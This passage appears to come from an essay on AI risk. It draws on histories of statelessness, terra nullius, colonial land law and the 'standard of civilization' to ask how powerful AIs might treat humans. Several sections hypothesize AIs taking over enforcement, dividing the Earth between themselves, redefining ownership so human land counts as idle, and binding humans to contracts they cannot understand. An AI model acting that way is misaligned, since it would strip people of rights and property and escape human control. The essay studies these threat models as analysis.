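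The Rohingya case mostly supports Arendt's account, but it makes the causes less clear. An army operation had already driven about 200,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 1978, four years before the citizenship law, and most of them returned under an agreement between the two governments. The loss of nationality was therefore partly a result of hostility that already existed. The law still mattered, because it gave officials a standing reason to refuse papers, movement and return. The army had also used Rohingya as forced labour for years. By Arendt's reasoning about slaves, their labour should have given the army a reason to keep them, but it drove them out anyway.

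UNHCR counted about 4.4 million people who were stateless or of undetermined nationality at the end of 2024, many of them Rohingya. The true number is certainly higher, because the count covered only about half the world's countries and left out most Palestinian refugees, who are the responsibility of another United Nations agency. People whom a government does not acknowledge are also hard to count. In its 2014 census, for example, Myanmar did not let people register as Rohingya. Arendt complained of similar undercounting in the 1950s. Governments then recognized about a million stateless people, while she put the number of *de facto* stateless, people without an effective nationality whatever their formal status, at more than ten million.

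### Claims that stateless people make for themselves

Arendt wrote of the stateless that "nobody wants even to oppress them". The philosopher Jacques Rancière replied in *Who Is the Subject of the Rights of Man?* (2004) that people did want to oppress them and had laws for doing it. The requirement that Rohingya get permits to marry supports his point, since officials would not regulate the marriages of people they had no interest in.

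Rancière's larger objection was that Arendt seemed to leave only two possibilities. Either human rights belong to people with no political standing and are worthless, or they belong to citizens and add nothing to what citizens already have. Rancière argued that they belong to whoever uses them to dispute an exclusion. During the French Revolution, Olympe de Gouges argued that if women were entitled to go to the scaffold, they were entitled to go to the assembly. The revolutionaries executed women as political enemies, so they could hardly claim that women's lives had nothing to do with politics. By arguing in public for the freedom and equality that the declaration of 1789 had promised them and the law denied them, women were exercising political rights they officially lacked. Rancière thought people in refugee camps could do the same.

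Howard (2017), in *The 'Right to Have Rights' 65 Years Later*, defends Arendt against this charge by arguing that Rancière overlooks the right to have rights itself. Howard understands this right as people's ability to act together politically before anyone has given them a status, not as a right to be some state's citizen, but admits that Arendt contradicts this view at some crucial moments. The political theorist Judith Shklar, at least in an early essay on statelessness, took Arendt more literally, as saying that the only fundamental right is to be the legal citizen of some state.

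Stateless and undocumented people have organized in several countries. Bot's *The Conditions of 'Savages'?* discusses We Are Here, a refugee collective in Amsterdam that has fought its members' legal and political exclusion since 2012. Ayten Gündoğdu's *Rightlessness in an Age of Rights* (2015) similarly discusses the Sans-Papiers, undocumented migrants in France who publicly claimed a right to stay. Gündoğdu agrees with Arendt that human rights declarations do not enforce themselves, but she thinks they are still useful because they give people something to appeal to. She leaves open whether such struggles will succeed.

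Stateless people sometimes gain citizenship by demanding it. The Makonde, whose families had come to Kenya from Mozambique decades earlier to work on plantations, marched to Nairobi in 2016 to demand citizenship, and the president ordered officials to register them. In 2019 a huge crowd of Rohingya gathered in a camp in Bangladesh to demand citizenship and a safe return to Myanmar. Myanmar did not give them citizenship, and Bangladesh restricted mobile phone service in the camps. The Makonde were few, and recognizing them placed little burden on Kenya. Such claims can work even when the claimants have almost no power, but they depend on a government that is willing to listen, and they can take generations. French women did not get the vote until 1944, although France had issued its Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen in 1789.

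Bot mainly criticizes Arendt's habit of comparing stateless people to "savages". Arendt sometimes treats the savage as a category that European racism invented, but at other times she writes as though Africans really had lived outside any political world. Bot quotes the cultural theorist Paul Gilroy, who says that the "abstractly naked human" in Arendt's account is better described as a racialized one. On this view, governments that felt no obligation to stateless people had already classed them as an inferior kind of people, rather than seeing them as merely human.

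If Gilroy is right, Arendt was too quick to conclude that being human counts for nothing by itself. It might have counted for more if governments had really seen the refugees simply as human. That would be some comfort to humans dealing with other humans. But AI powers could exclude people without denying their humanity, because being human could be what marked them as outsiders.

### Laws that protect persons

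Some legal systems do protect people who are not citizens. In 1880 San Francisco required anyone running a laundry in a wooden building to get the city's permission. The authorities refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved nearly all the others. Yick Wo, a Chinese subject who had run a laundry there for many years, went to jail for operating without a permit. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the United States Supreme Court ordered his release. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws, and the judges held that "any person" included foreigners.

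The case shows that a society can write its rules to cover everyone within its jurisdiction and enforce them for an unpopular minority that cannot vote. But Congress had barred Chinese labourers from entering the country in 1882, and the Supreme Court upheld their exclusion in 1889. A Chinese man in San Francisco had rights against the city, but the federal government could still decide who was allowed to be there. He also had a state, China, which had a treaty with the United States.

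Besides covering property, the 1954 Convention requires governments that join it to give stateless people access to their courts and to make naturalization easier where they can. Governments may not expel stateless people who are lawfully present except for reasons of national security or public order. Many are not lawfully present, so they miss some of the treaty's most useful protections. Neither Myanmar nor Bangladesh had joined the treaty when the Rohingya fled.

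The philosopher Seyla Benhabib sees these legal developments as a reason to rethink Arendt's phrase. In *Is There a Human Right to Democracy?*, she defines the right to have rights as each person's claim that the world community recognize and protect them as a legal person, whether or not they belong to a state. Segalerba's *Observations on Seyla Benhabib's Interpretations of the Cosmopolitan Rights* explains that Benhabib thinks the covenants and conventions states have signed profoundly changed rights and how people interpret them. She is surely right that a refugee today can appeal to much more law than a refugee in 1935. But Gündoğdu points out that many refugees and undocumented migrants still have fragile legal standing, and that governments routinely detain and deport them or leave them in camps for years.

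The new law also still depends on states to act on it. In 2019 The Gambia, a small West African country, used the treaty against genocide to take Myanmar to the International Court of Justice over its treatment of the Rohingya. In January 2020 the court ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts and preserve evidence. Only states can be parties before the court, so the Rohingya could not have brought the case themselves and were heard because a member of international society chose to bring it for them.

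### When a state survives but cannot protect

Every protection in this history, from a French passport to an order of the world court, depended on governments that humans ran. If AIs came to control the means of enforcement, such as the police, the armed forces and payment systems, human states could still pass laws and issue passports. A judge could still rule that an AI had unlawfully taken a family's farm, but the family would get it back only if an AI chose to return it.

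This would resemble de facto statelessness. The term has no agreed legal definition, and UNHCR has tended to apply it only to people outside their own country, so humans living at home among AI powers would not strictly qualify. The Polish Jews are in some ways a closer parallel. They were still Polish citizens living in Poland, but the Polish state could do nothing for them.

Formal authority can also become ineffective without a conquest. Arendt noticed that interwar governments had no law for stateless people and left them to the police. In France the interior minister was legally in charge of the police, but he could only rarely cancel a police expulsion order, while an order from his own ministry was often easy to undo. The police had gained real authority over people whom the law did not cover, and Arendt thought this endangered citizens too. People who hand enforcement to AIs may likewise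 keep the legal right to overrule them long after they can no longer do so in practice.

Her test can be adapted to check for this. If someone would get more of a hearing by damaging an AI's property than by complaining that an AI had damaged hers, the AIs have a procedure for dealing with humans as offenders but not as holders of rights. People could apply this test while their own courts were still working normally.

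The history also weakens the argument that AIs will respect humans because AIs arise inside human law. German Jews had lived under the same law as the officials who took away their citizenship, and it did not save them. Shared humanity did not protect them either, from those officials or from the democratic governments that turned refugees back while professing to believe in the rights of man.

The parallel is weak in other ways. A stateless person deals with other humans, who may recognize something of themselves in her. Other states can also give her a nationality, as the United States gave one to Arendt. Mexico took in Spanish refugees after their civil war, and the United States treated stateless immigrants like other foreigners because it saw all newcomers as future citizens. AI powers might not have anything like citizenship to offer. An AI might protect some humans, but if no other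 AI power recognized them, they would depend entirely on that AI's goodwill. If every AI power refused to protect them, humans would have nowhere else to seek asylum.

Unlike stateless refugees, however, humans would still be living on their own land, under their own governments, and in far greater numbers than any refugee population has reached. An AI power that wanted the land would have to remove them, live alongside them, or treat their possession of it as having no legal weight.

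## Terra nullius: how inhabited land was treated as unowned

European governments could admit that people lived on the land they wanted and still treat it as terra nullius, belonging to no one. They needed an argument for taking it because they believed in property, punished thieves at home and expected other governments to respect their borders. An AI that had learned to respect property might find the same argument useful, though one that cared nothing for human law could take the land without it.

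### The argument in three steps

The claimant defines ownership by something its own people do with land, observes that the inhabitants don't do it, and concludes that nobody owns the land and anyone may acquire it by occupation. The definition of ownership came mainly from philosophers. The rule that unowned land can be acquired by occupation came from Roman law, under which a wild animal belonged to whoever caught it.

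John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people own their labour and so come to own whatever they mix it with, provided they leave enough for others. An Indian who killed a deer owned it, but for land the labour that counted was farming, and a man owned as much as he could till and use. Locke supported this by comparing yields. He guessed that an acre of English wheat was worth £5 a year to mankind, while an equally fertile acre in America brought its Indian owner less than a thousandth of that, or about a penny.

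Locke made an exception for the unploughed common land of many English villages. He said that no one could enclose it without the other commoners' consent, because they held it in common by agreement. Native American peoples also had rules about who could hunt and plant where, so the same reasoning should have protected their land, but Locke treated it as still in the state of nature. Scholars disagree about how far he meant to justify colonization. The 1669 constitution of Carolina, which he helped to draft, declared that the natives' "idolatry, ignorance, or mistake" gave colonists no right to expel them.

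Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist whom officials and judges consulted for more than a century, argued that peoples had a duty to cultivate their land. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), he wrote that those who lived by hunting or herding took up more land than they would need if they worked it properly. He concluded that they could not complain if more industrious nations that were short of room took part of it, but not all. He called the Spanish conquest of Peru and Mexico a usurpation, and he praised the Puritans of New England for buying their land from the Indians even though they already had a royal charter.

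Inhabitants can dispute the finding about how they live by pointing to a field or a fence, but they have a much harder time disputing the definition, because the claimant chose it. In Australia, the Gunditjmara people had dug channels to trap eels thousands of years before the British arrived, and people across the continent burned grassland to attract game. They were managing the land, but an English farmer would not have recognized what they did as work.

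### A quarrel about a park

In 1823 the governor of New South Wales granted a settler 1,400 acres near Sydney but kept the right to take back up to ten acres for public purposes. In 1882 the colonial government took ten acres for a park. William Cooper, who by then owned the estate, sued under an English rule against property rights that might take effect too far in the future. In *Cooper v Stuart* (1889), the Privy Council's committee of judges in London had to decide on appeal whether that rule had applied in the colony when the governor made the grant.

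Lord Watson, who delivered the judgment, said that how English law applied depended on the kind of colony. Where Britain had conquered a country or received it by treaty, there was already an established system of law. But he said New South Wales had been "practically unoccupied, without settled inhabitants or settled law" when Britain peacefully annexed it. In his view it had no land law either, so English law came in with the settlers, as far as it suited a young colony. Cooper lost because the rule he relied on did not suit a young colony.

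At least 300,000 people were living in Australia when the first British convicts landed in 1788. None of their descendants took part in the case, and the parties disputed no facts, so nobody gave evidence about Aboriginal land law. Watson cited the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, but the passage he quoted was about an "uninhabited country". *Reflections On Blackstone*, a page from Australia's National Film and Sound Archive, points out that Blackstone had written of lands that were "desert and uncultivated", and that by "desert" he meant deserted. Watson extended the rule from empty countries to an inhabited one by using the word "practically".

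The Privy Council's description of New South Wales had consequences far beyond a park, because lawyers afterwards treated it as authoritative. In English law all title to land had to go back to a grant from the Crown, NFSA explains, and people who had been there before the Crown had no such grant. The description also left Aboriginal people in a worse legal position than a conquered people, who under British law kept their own laws until the Crown changed them. Aboriginal people would have been better off legally if Britain had admitted that it often fought them for the land.

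In 1971 the judge Richard Blackburn ruled against a group of Yolngu clans in northern Australia who had gone to court to stop a bauxite mine. He had heard detailed evidence about their law and said that if any system deserved the name "a government of laws, and not of men", theirs did. But in his view, whether Australia had been a settled colony was a question of law that earlier cases had decided, and new facts about the people who lived there could not reopen it.

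In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), six of the seven judges of the High Court of Australia held that the Meriam people's title to their land on the Murray Islands had survived Queensland's annexation of the islands in 1879. Eddie Koiki Mabo and four other Meriam people had begun the case ten years earlier. Justice Gerard Brennan distinguished Britain's power to govern a territory from its ownership of the soil, which Cooper v Stuart had conflated. Governing the islands would have made the Crown their owner only if they had no other owner. In a passage that the legal scholar Garth Nettheim reproduces, Brennan wrote that this depended "on the hypothesis that there was nobody in occupation", but the Meriam people were living there.

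The judges also changed the first step of the argument. They held that a people's own laws and customs determine its rights in its land, so it no longer has to show that it used the land as an English farmer would have. The change came late. Native title does not survive where the Crown has granted the land to someone else in a way inconsistent with it, according to the Australian Constitution Centre's *High Court overturns 200 years of common law*, and by 1992 such grants covered most of the places where Australians lived. Claimants must also show that they have kept up their traditional laws and customs. In 2002 the Yorta Yorta people of south-eastern Australia lost because settlers had driven them off their land so thoroughly that the courts found their connection to those laws and customs broken.

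### A right to stay but not to sell

In North America, by contrast, British and later American governments usually accepted that the inhabitants had some right to the land. The U.S. Supreme Court defined that right in *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh* (1823). Land speculators had bought land from the chiefs of the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations in 1773 and 1775, and a rival claimant held some of it under a grant from the United States. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the nations had rightfully possessed the land and that their chiefs had authority to sell it, but he held that American courts could not recognize the sales.

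His explanation was mainly about Europeans. The governments that reached America all wanted land there, and they needed a rule for dividing it to avoid war with each other. They agreed that discovery gave a title against every other European government. The discoverer then had the sole right to buy the land from the people who lived on it, or to conquer it, and "no other power could interpose between them". The inhabitants kept a right of occupancy, which let them stay and use the land, but they could sell it only to the government that had claimed it.

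One of Marshall's examples was the 1763 treaty that ended the Seven Years' War, in which Britain and France drew a boundary down the middle of the Mississippi through country mostly held by Indians. Marshall said that if Britain had afterwards bought land from Indians west of the river, France would have treated the purchase as an invasion. Even after a long war, the two governments respected each other's exclusive right to buy land on their own side. This hurt the people who lived there, because they could have bargained between competing buyers but had to take whatever price a single government offered.

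Marshall seems to have been uneasy about this. He called it an "extravagant" pretension to treat the discovery of an inhabited country as conquest, and he declined to decide whether farmers had any right to expel hunters. But he said a court could not question a rule on which most of the country's property depended. He found "some excuse, if not justification" in the character of the Indians, whom he described as fierce people living mostly off the forest, although many eastern nations grew maize.

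Occupancy gave American Indians much more than Aboriginal Australians got. The government normally had to make a treaty and pay something, and the inhabitants could stay until it did. But this protection depended on what the government chose to do. Within twenty years, the United States had forced the Cherokee, who had farms and a written constitution, to move west. In 1955 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could take land held only by Indian occupancy without compensation, unless Congress had recognized the Indians' title.

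### Notice to the other powers

Sixty years after Marshall's judgment, European governments were claiming land in Africa faster than they could agree on boundaries. The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 was meant to prevent disputes among them. The German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885* lists fourteen participating states. They included the Ottoman Empire and the United States, but no government from sub-Saharan Africa.

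Article 34 of the General Act, the conference's final agreement, required a power that took new land on the African coast or set up a protectorate there to notify the other signatories, so that they could "make good any claims of their own". It did not require anyone to notify the people who lived on the land. Article 35 required the power to establish enough authority on the coast to protect existing rights and freedom of trade. The American delegate, John Kasson, suggested also requiring the inhabitants' voluntary consent, but the other delegates did not adopt the idea.

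The two articles applied only to coasts, few of which were still unclaimed, and the powers divided most of the interior later in treaties between two or three governments at a time. But the pattern was the same as in Marshall's America. Each government owed the others notice and a chance to object, but owed the inhabitants neither. The delegates did include a consent clause for the eastern part of the free-trade zone, where independent states such as Zanzibar held territory. The free-trade rules applied there only if those states agreed.

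In Article 6, the signatories bound themselves to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", to improve their moral and material condition, and to help suppress slavery. They named no one to supervise these promises in places that a power ruled. For other places they planned an international commission, but they never set it up. A complaint about the commission's agents would have had to go through the consul of the complainant's country, and most Africans in the Congo basin had no country that the powers recognized.

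King Leopold II of Belgium, whose private organization had joined the agreement, became ruler of the new Congo Free State, the territory at the centre of these promises. In July 1885 his government declared that all vacant land belonged to the state. Villagers could keep the land they lived on and cultivated, but the forest where they hunted and gathered counted as vacant, as it would have under Locke's theory. The forest turned out to contain rubber, which Leopold's agents forced villagers to collect. They held villagers' families hostage and burned villages that brought in too little. Many historians estimate that millions died, though there was no census to confirm the number. Foreign governments took years to act, and Belgium did not take over the territory from the king until 1908.

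### Whether states really treated such land as empty

In practice, European states did not treat all non-European land as unowned. In *Western Sahara* (1975), an advisory opinion requested by the United Nations, the International Court of Justice considered whether the territory had been terra nullius when Spain colonized it in 1884, and decided unanimously that it had not. The judges found that, whatever jurists had written, states at the time generally acquired the land of peoples with a social and political organization through agreements with local rulers, rather than treating it as terra nullius.

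The people of Western Sahara were mostly nomads, who herded animals and grew crops where the rain allowed. The International Court of Justice described how tribes held pasture in common, how a water-hole belonged to the tribe that made it, and how a sheikh governed with the assent of an assembly. Spain based its claim on documents that chiefs had signed, and never argued that the country was empty. According to the Court, then, people did not have to farm to count as owners, as long as they had an organization that could act for them.

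The Court was not asked, however, to decide whether the agreements were fair or even valid. In the Niger Delta, according to the Urhobo Digital Library Museum's *Colonial History*, British officials brought treaties already written in English from England and gave the chiefs their own interpretation of the terms. The Itsekiri signed one in July 1884 and lost their sovereignty by it. A power that needed a signature had a reason to find a chief, but didn't necessarily care whether he understood the treaty. The judges also found that neither Morocco nor Mauritania had a claim of sovereignty that should prevent the people of Western Sahara from deciding their own future. Within three weeks Morocco had sent some 350,000 civilians across the border, and it still holds most of the territory.

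Historians disagree about whether the British in Australia thought in terms of terra nullius. Henry Reynolds made the phrase famous in *The Law of the Land* (1987), where he argued that Britain had wrongly treated the continent as unowned. The Australian Dictionary of Biography puts terra nullius "at the heart of Australian law since 1788". Michael Connor replied to Reynolds in *The Invention of Terra Nullius* (2005) that colonial officials had never used the term, and that historians and judges had read a modern doctrine back into the past. The words indeed do not appear in Cooper v Stuart. An article in The Advocate, a Canadian legal magazine, adds that Brennan confused terra nullius, which concerns how states acquire territory, with the separate rules on which law applied in a settled colony.

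Andrew Fitzmaurice's research on the phrase's history suggests that Connor was right about the words but inferred too much from this. Lawyers began to use similar expressions in the late nineteenth century, partly in arguments about Africa, and *terra nullius* itself became common only in the twentieth. The idea that unused things belong to whoever takes them first was much older, and writers had used it both to defend colonization and to attack it. Officials in Sydney could act on the idea without a name for it. When the settler John Batman tried to buy a large area around what is now Melbourne from its Aboriginal inhabitants in 1835, the governor declared the purchase void and warned that anyone on the land would be trespassing on vacant Crown land.

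### Why Britain made treaties in some places

*Possessing the Pacific* (2007), by the legal historian Stuart Banner, compares how colonial governments around the Pacific treated indigenous land. The contrast between Australia and New Zealand is especially useful because the British government colonized both within about fifty years, and its officials had read the same philosophers.

Britain took Australia without paying for it, although it had not set out to do so. English colonists in North America had long bought land, often because it was cheaper than fighting for it. In 1768 the Admiralty told James Cook to take possession of places in the southern continent with the consent of the natives. In the 1780s a committee looking for somewhere to send convicts considered the south-western coast of Africa and expected to pay the inhabitants rent. But Cook and the naturalist Joseph Banks had reported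 that eastern Australia had few people and no farms. When a parliamentary committee asked Banks in 1785 whether Britain could buy land there, he said it was unlikely, because the people wanted nothing the British could offer except food. He also thought they would put up little resistance.

Colonists soon learned that Aboriginal people were far more numerous than Banks had supposed and had definite territories. By then the government was granting land to settlers, and every grant made the mistake harder to admit. When the British government authorized a colony in South Australia in 1836, it included a clause to protect land that Aboriginal people actually occupied, but the colonists largely ignored it.

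New Zealand looked different to the British. Māori grew crops in fenced gardens and sold potatoes to visiting ships. They had chiefs who could speak for their people, as well as forts and thousands of muskets. In the Treaty of Waitangi (1840), Britain promised the chiefs possession of their lands for as long as they wished, and the chiefs agreed to sell land only to the Crown. More than 500 chiefs eventually signed. The table compares these cases with others from this history, describing each people as the newcomers saw them.

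| People and date | Visible farming | Leaders to negotiate with | Capacity to fight | First treatment of their land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Australians, 1788 | None that Britain recognized | None that Britain recognized | Raids, without firearms | Taken without treaty or payment |
| Māori, 1840 | Gardens and export crops | Many chiefs | Forts and muskets | Treaty, then purchase |
| Nations of the Ohio country, 1763 | Maize fields, often disregarded | Chiefs | Enough to threaten the colonies | Settlement banned; only the Crown could buy |
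| Tribes of Western Sahara, 1884 | Very little | Sheikhs and assemblies | Armed, often against each other | Agreements with chiefs |
| Tongans, 1875–1900 | Gardens | One king | Slight against a European navy | Remained in Tongan hands |

Farming clearly helped, but the Sahara shows that it wasn't necessary. Having someone to negotiate with may have mattered more. Tonga's king had united the islands and issued a constitution in 1875 that prohibited the sale of land to foreigners, and the country kept its land even after it became a British protectorate. Banner contrasts Tonga with Fiji, where rival chiefs sold large areas before Britain took over. Governments also wanted an agreement more when the inhabitants were able to fight. Marshall attributed the royal proclamation of 1763, which reserved land for the Indians, partly to their being "too powerful and brave not to be dreaded".

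These differences do not explain everything. Similar peoples lived on both sides of the border between British Columbia and the Washington Territory in the 1850s, but the American government made treaties across most of Washington and British Columbia took most of its land without any. Local governors and the order in which settlers and officials arrived also mattered. There are too few cases to say how much each factor counted, and their effects are hard to separate because peoples with strong leaders were often good at fighting too.

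As settlers in New Zealand later came to outnumber Māori, the government fought wars against some of the tribes in the 1860s and confiscated about three million acres. It also set up a court that converted shared tribal land into individual titles, which were much easier for settlers to buy. In 1877 the chief justice dismissed the treaty as "a simple nullity" because he thought Māori had been too primitive to make one. Māori still had farms and chiefs, but Britain no longer needed to avoid fighting them.

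### Two AIs dividing the Earth

Humans today would pass all of these tests. Their fields and cities are visible from space, their governments sign treaties every week, and some have nuclear weapons. If the first powerful AIs treated humans as Britain treated Māori in 1840, the AIs would buy what they wanted.

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), don't expect that to last. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine two AIs that agree on what belongs to each and promise not to touch each other's things without negotiating. If humans could not put up much of a fight, such AIs would not need to declare that most of the Earth's resources belong to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs would strongly prefer this arrangement to a "joint hallucination" in which slow primates own almost everything.

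This is very close to what Britain and France did along the Mississippi, with the important difference that they left the inhabitants a right of occupancy. Colonial governments also bought a great deal of land and sometimes kept their bargains for decades, so Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to write so broadly that people did not respect the property of other cultures until relatively recently. But the exceptions support their more careful claim, because governments were most willing to buy from people who would have been hard to fight.

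Humans would probably lose that capacity first. An AI that could disable weapons or defend itself against them would have little to fear from human armies. But humans might still be able to do some damage after they could no longer hope to win, and in the earlier model of repeated theft, that could be enough to deter the taker.

Human governments could outlast human armies, but they would protect property only if AIs had a reason to ask for their consent. European powers often wanted chiefs' signatures to show to other European powers. AIs might want human consent to prove their title to other AIs, if they had a rule that land must be bought from its owner. Humans would then have something to sell even if they were helpless. But they might sign an AI-drafted contract that none of them fully understood, much as the Itsekiri chiefs signed a treaty in a foreign language. AIs could also keep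 the price low by agreeing that only one of them could buy from each country. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than a legislature might even decide that there was nobody to negotiate with.

AIs would see that humans use the land. The danger is that they would change the test of ownership from cultivation to efficient use. This would hardly require a new theory, because Locke was already comparing yields when he valued the Indian's acre at a penny. A wheat field stores about one per cent of the sunlight that falls on it, and often less, while ordinary solar panels turn about twenty per cent into electricity. An AI that defined ownership by useful output could therefore judge the best farm in England nearly idle, and houses and parks even less productive.

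Existing law provides some defence against this. In most countries an owner may leave land unused for years without losing it, and a government that takes it for a better purpose usually has to pay. The British brought Crown titles to Australia, where nobody else had one. But if AIs or the companies that run them own property, their titles come from the same registers and courts as everyone else's, so they could not easily declare that a family's deed had never been valid without casting doubt on their own.

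Hawaiian rulers tried to secure this kind of protection in advance. In 1848 they began dividing the kingdom's land into private holdings of a kind that foreigners recognized, partly hoping that titles would survive a foreign takeover. When the United States annexed Hawaii fifty years later, it respected private titles but took about 1.8 million acres of public and royal land. The division had also made land easier to buy, and by then foreigners owned much of the private land.

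Marshall's reason for leaving the settlers' titles alone would at first favour humans, because most of the world's property depends on the rules now in force. But if AIs acquired a large share of the Earth under a different rule, the same reasoning would protect what they had taken. An Australian court rejected the original mistake only after 204 years, and even then it left land the Crown had already granted with the people who held it.

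## The standard of civilization: how outsiders were tested for membership

China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire had cities, tax collectors and written laws, so no European government could plausibly claim that they were empty. Conquering them would have been expensive. European governments instead signed treaties with them on worse terms than they gave one another, and justified the difference by saying that these states were not yet civilized.

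In principle, a state could pass this test and become an equal. That makes the standard of civilization a more encouraging precedent than terra nullius for humans outside a society of AI powers, because people can prepare for a test if they have some idea of what it will measure.

### What a candidate had to show

The political scientist Gerrit Gong reconstructed the test in a 1984 book. In its most developed form it had five conditions, as Prott (1987) sets out in *The Standard of 'Civilization'*, a review of the book. A civilized state

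- guaranteed life, dignity and property, and the freedom to travel, trade and worship, especially for foreigners;
- had an organized bureaucracy that ran the country with some efficiency and could organize its defence;
- kept to generally accepted international law, including the laws of war, and had courts and published laws that gave justice to foreigners and natives alike;
- maintained permanent channels for diplomacy;
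- broadly followed the customs of "civilized" society, which condemned slavery, polygamy and suttee, the burning of widows.

The standard was uncodified, and Gong put it into this form long afterwards. He himself described its logic as circular, since any country that did not live like liberal Europe failed. Existing members did not have to meet the standard. The United States kept slavery until 1865 and Brazil until 1888, and neither lost its membership.

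A state that failed to meet the standard was subject to what historians call unequal treaties. A European accused of a crime in China or Japan was tried by his own country's consul instead of a local judge, and the local government could not raise its tariffs above a fixed level. According to Lai (2014), in *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, Gong identified two uses of the standard. It protected Europeans' lives and property in countries whose courts they did not trust, and it gave jurists a reason to deny those countries legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law. According to *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept*, it also served to justify colonialism.

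Many jurists of the time thought that recognition created legal personality. On their view, a country with a government, a people and a territory became a state in international law only when existing members recognized it. Most lawyers today think that recognition merely acknowledges a state that already exists.

In 1883 the Scottish jurist James Lorimer divided humanity into three zones. He thought Europe and the Americas were entitled to full political recognition, and Turkey, Persia, China, Siam and Japan to partial recognition. In his scheme everyone else, like Arendt's refugees, could claim only to be human, and got the lowest level, "natural, or mere human recognition". Lorimer thought lawyers did not have to apply the law of nations to this last group, or even to the middle one.

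### The Ottoman Empire and Japan

The Ottoman Empire was admitted first, largely because it was useful against Russia. Britain and France had fought beside it in the Crimean War to stop Russian expansion. In the Treaty of Paris (1856), which ended the war, the powers declared that the Ottoman government could share in the advantages of Europe's public law and promised to respect the empire's independence and territory. The sultan had just issued an edict promising his Christian subjects equal treatment.

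But Europeans in the empire still answered to their own consuls. Sultans had granted foreign merchants this privilege centuries earlier, when the empire was strong and the grants did it little harm. The grants, known as capitulations, had since become treaty rights that the Ottomans could not withdraw. The Ottoman delegate in Paris asked the powers to end them, and the powers agreed to discuss the matter later but never did. When the Ottoman government cancelled the capitulations in 1914, even its new ally Germany protested. The promise about territory also gave the empire little protection. Within thirty years of that promise, France had taken Tunisia, and Britain had taken over Cyprus and occupied Egypt.

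Japan worked much harder to qualify. After American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, the American consul Townsend Harris negotiated a treaty with the usual unequal terms. He cited the law of nations to support his demands, but Shahabuddin (2019) notes in *The 'Standard of Civilization' in International Law* that the Japanese officials hardly knew what he was referring to. In 1871 a delegation of Japan's leaders left for America and Europe to ask for better terms. The Americans were sympathetic but did nothing. The European governments said they must also receive anything the United States gained from a new treaty, while keeping their old privileges.

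At a dinner in Berlin in 1873, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck told the Japanese visitors that great powers used the law of nations when it suited them and force when it didn't. Lai treats this trip as a turning point, after which the Japanese saw international law as a set of technical rules that a skilful state could use, rather than as universal justice. Five years later Fukuzawa Yukichi, the most influential Japanese writer of the period, wrote that a hundred volumes of international law were worth less than a few cannons.

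Japan adopted a constitution on the Prussian model and wrote criminal, civil and procedural codes with the help of foreign experts. Its foreign minister held Western-style balls and garden parties to help the negotiations. In July 1894 Britain finally agreed to give up its consular courts in five years, on condition that Japan first bring its new codes into force. Japan declared war on China about two weeks later.

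Japan fought this war partly to show that it met the standard of civilization. The emperor promised in his declaration of war that Japan would observe international law, and the army and navy each had a legal adviser who later published an account of the war in a European language. When Japanese troops captured Port Arthur, they spent four days killing people who were not fighting, including women and children. Thomas Holland, a professor of international law at Oxford, said that only thirty-six Chinese were reportedly left alive in the city. He nonetheless judged that, apart from this "lamentable outburst of savagery", Japan had behaved like the most civilized nations of Western Europe.

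Miyazaki (2022), in *Master Practitioner of International Law*, argues that obeying the rules earned Japan only ordinary membership, and that it reached a high rank by learning to use the rules for its own purposes, which included persuading foreign jurists to excuse its violations. The consular courts closed in 1899, Britain became an ally in 1902, and Japan defeated Russia in 1905. In 1906 the writer Okakura Kakuzō remarked that Westerners had called Japan barbarous while it practised the arts of peace, and civilized once it began slaughtering people in Manchuria. The other powers still did not treat Japan as an equal in everything, and its proposal on racial equality failed at the Paris Peace Conference in 1919.

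### China and Siam

China had learned its international law from an American missionary, W. A. P. Martin, who translated a standard treatise by the lawyer Henry Wheaton in 1864. By then, European jurists mostly regarded international law as rules that states made through treaties and practice. But Martin presented it as a natural order binding all nations, in terms familiar to Confucian readers, because he wanted them to accept Western law and Christianity. For thirty years, Chinese officials who read no foreign language had to rely on his translations.

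The translation proved useful in 1864, when a Prussian warship seized Danish merchant ships in Chinese waters and Chinese officials cited Wheaton until Prussia released them. But in Lai's view, the officials never understood that there was a contest over who counted as civilized. In the war with Japan, the two fleets were similar in size, but China had no professional international lawyers to answer the books that Japan's advisers published.

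In 1900, during the Boxer uprising against foreigners, Chinese forces besieged the foreign embassies in Beijing, and a soldier killed the German minister. The jurist Thomas Lawrence, who had been hopeful about China in 1895, now excluded it from the community of international law. Georg Jellinek, a leading German jurist, wrote that the fighting with China lay outside international law. He thought that European soldiers should act humanely to avoid degrading themselves, but that China had no right to demand it. Hume had proposed the same treatment for imagined creatures weaker than humans.

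Britain promised in 1902 to give up its consular courts in China once it was satisfied with the state of Chinese laws, their administration "and other considerations". China wrote new codes and opened new courts. In 1926 an international commission inspected them and asked for further reforms.

In an 1855 treaty, Siam, now Thailand, let Britain set up consular courts and fixed its own import duties at 3 per cent. Its kings hired European legal advisers, abolished slavery and issued a modern penal code. They also gave up Cambodian provinces to France in 1907 and claims to four Malay states to Britain in 1909, in exchange for more authority over foreigners in Siamese courts. Siam stayed independent partly because it was a useful buffer between British and French colonies. The table shows when each of the four states ended foreign jurisdiction and what had changed in its bargaining position.

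| State | Legal reforms by then | Foreign jurisdiction ended | Bargaining position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Constitution, Western-style codes | 1899 | Britain feared Russia; Japan had beaten China |
| Ottoman Empire, then Turkey | Equality edict, partly Western codes | 1923 | Turkish forces had driven out a Greek army |
| Siam | Codes, new courts, end of slavery | Late 1930s | Had ceded land and joined the Allies in the First World War |
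| China | Codes, some new courts | 1943, for Britain and the United States | Wartime ally against Japan, which held most of the major ports |

### Whether there was a standard at all

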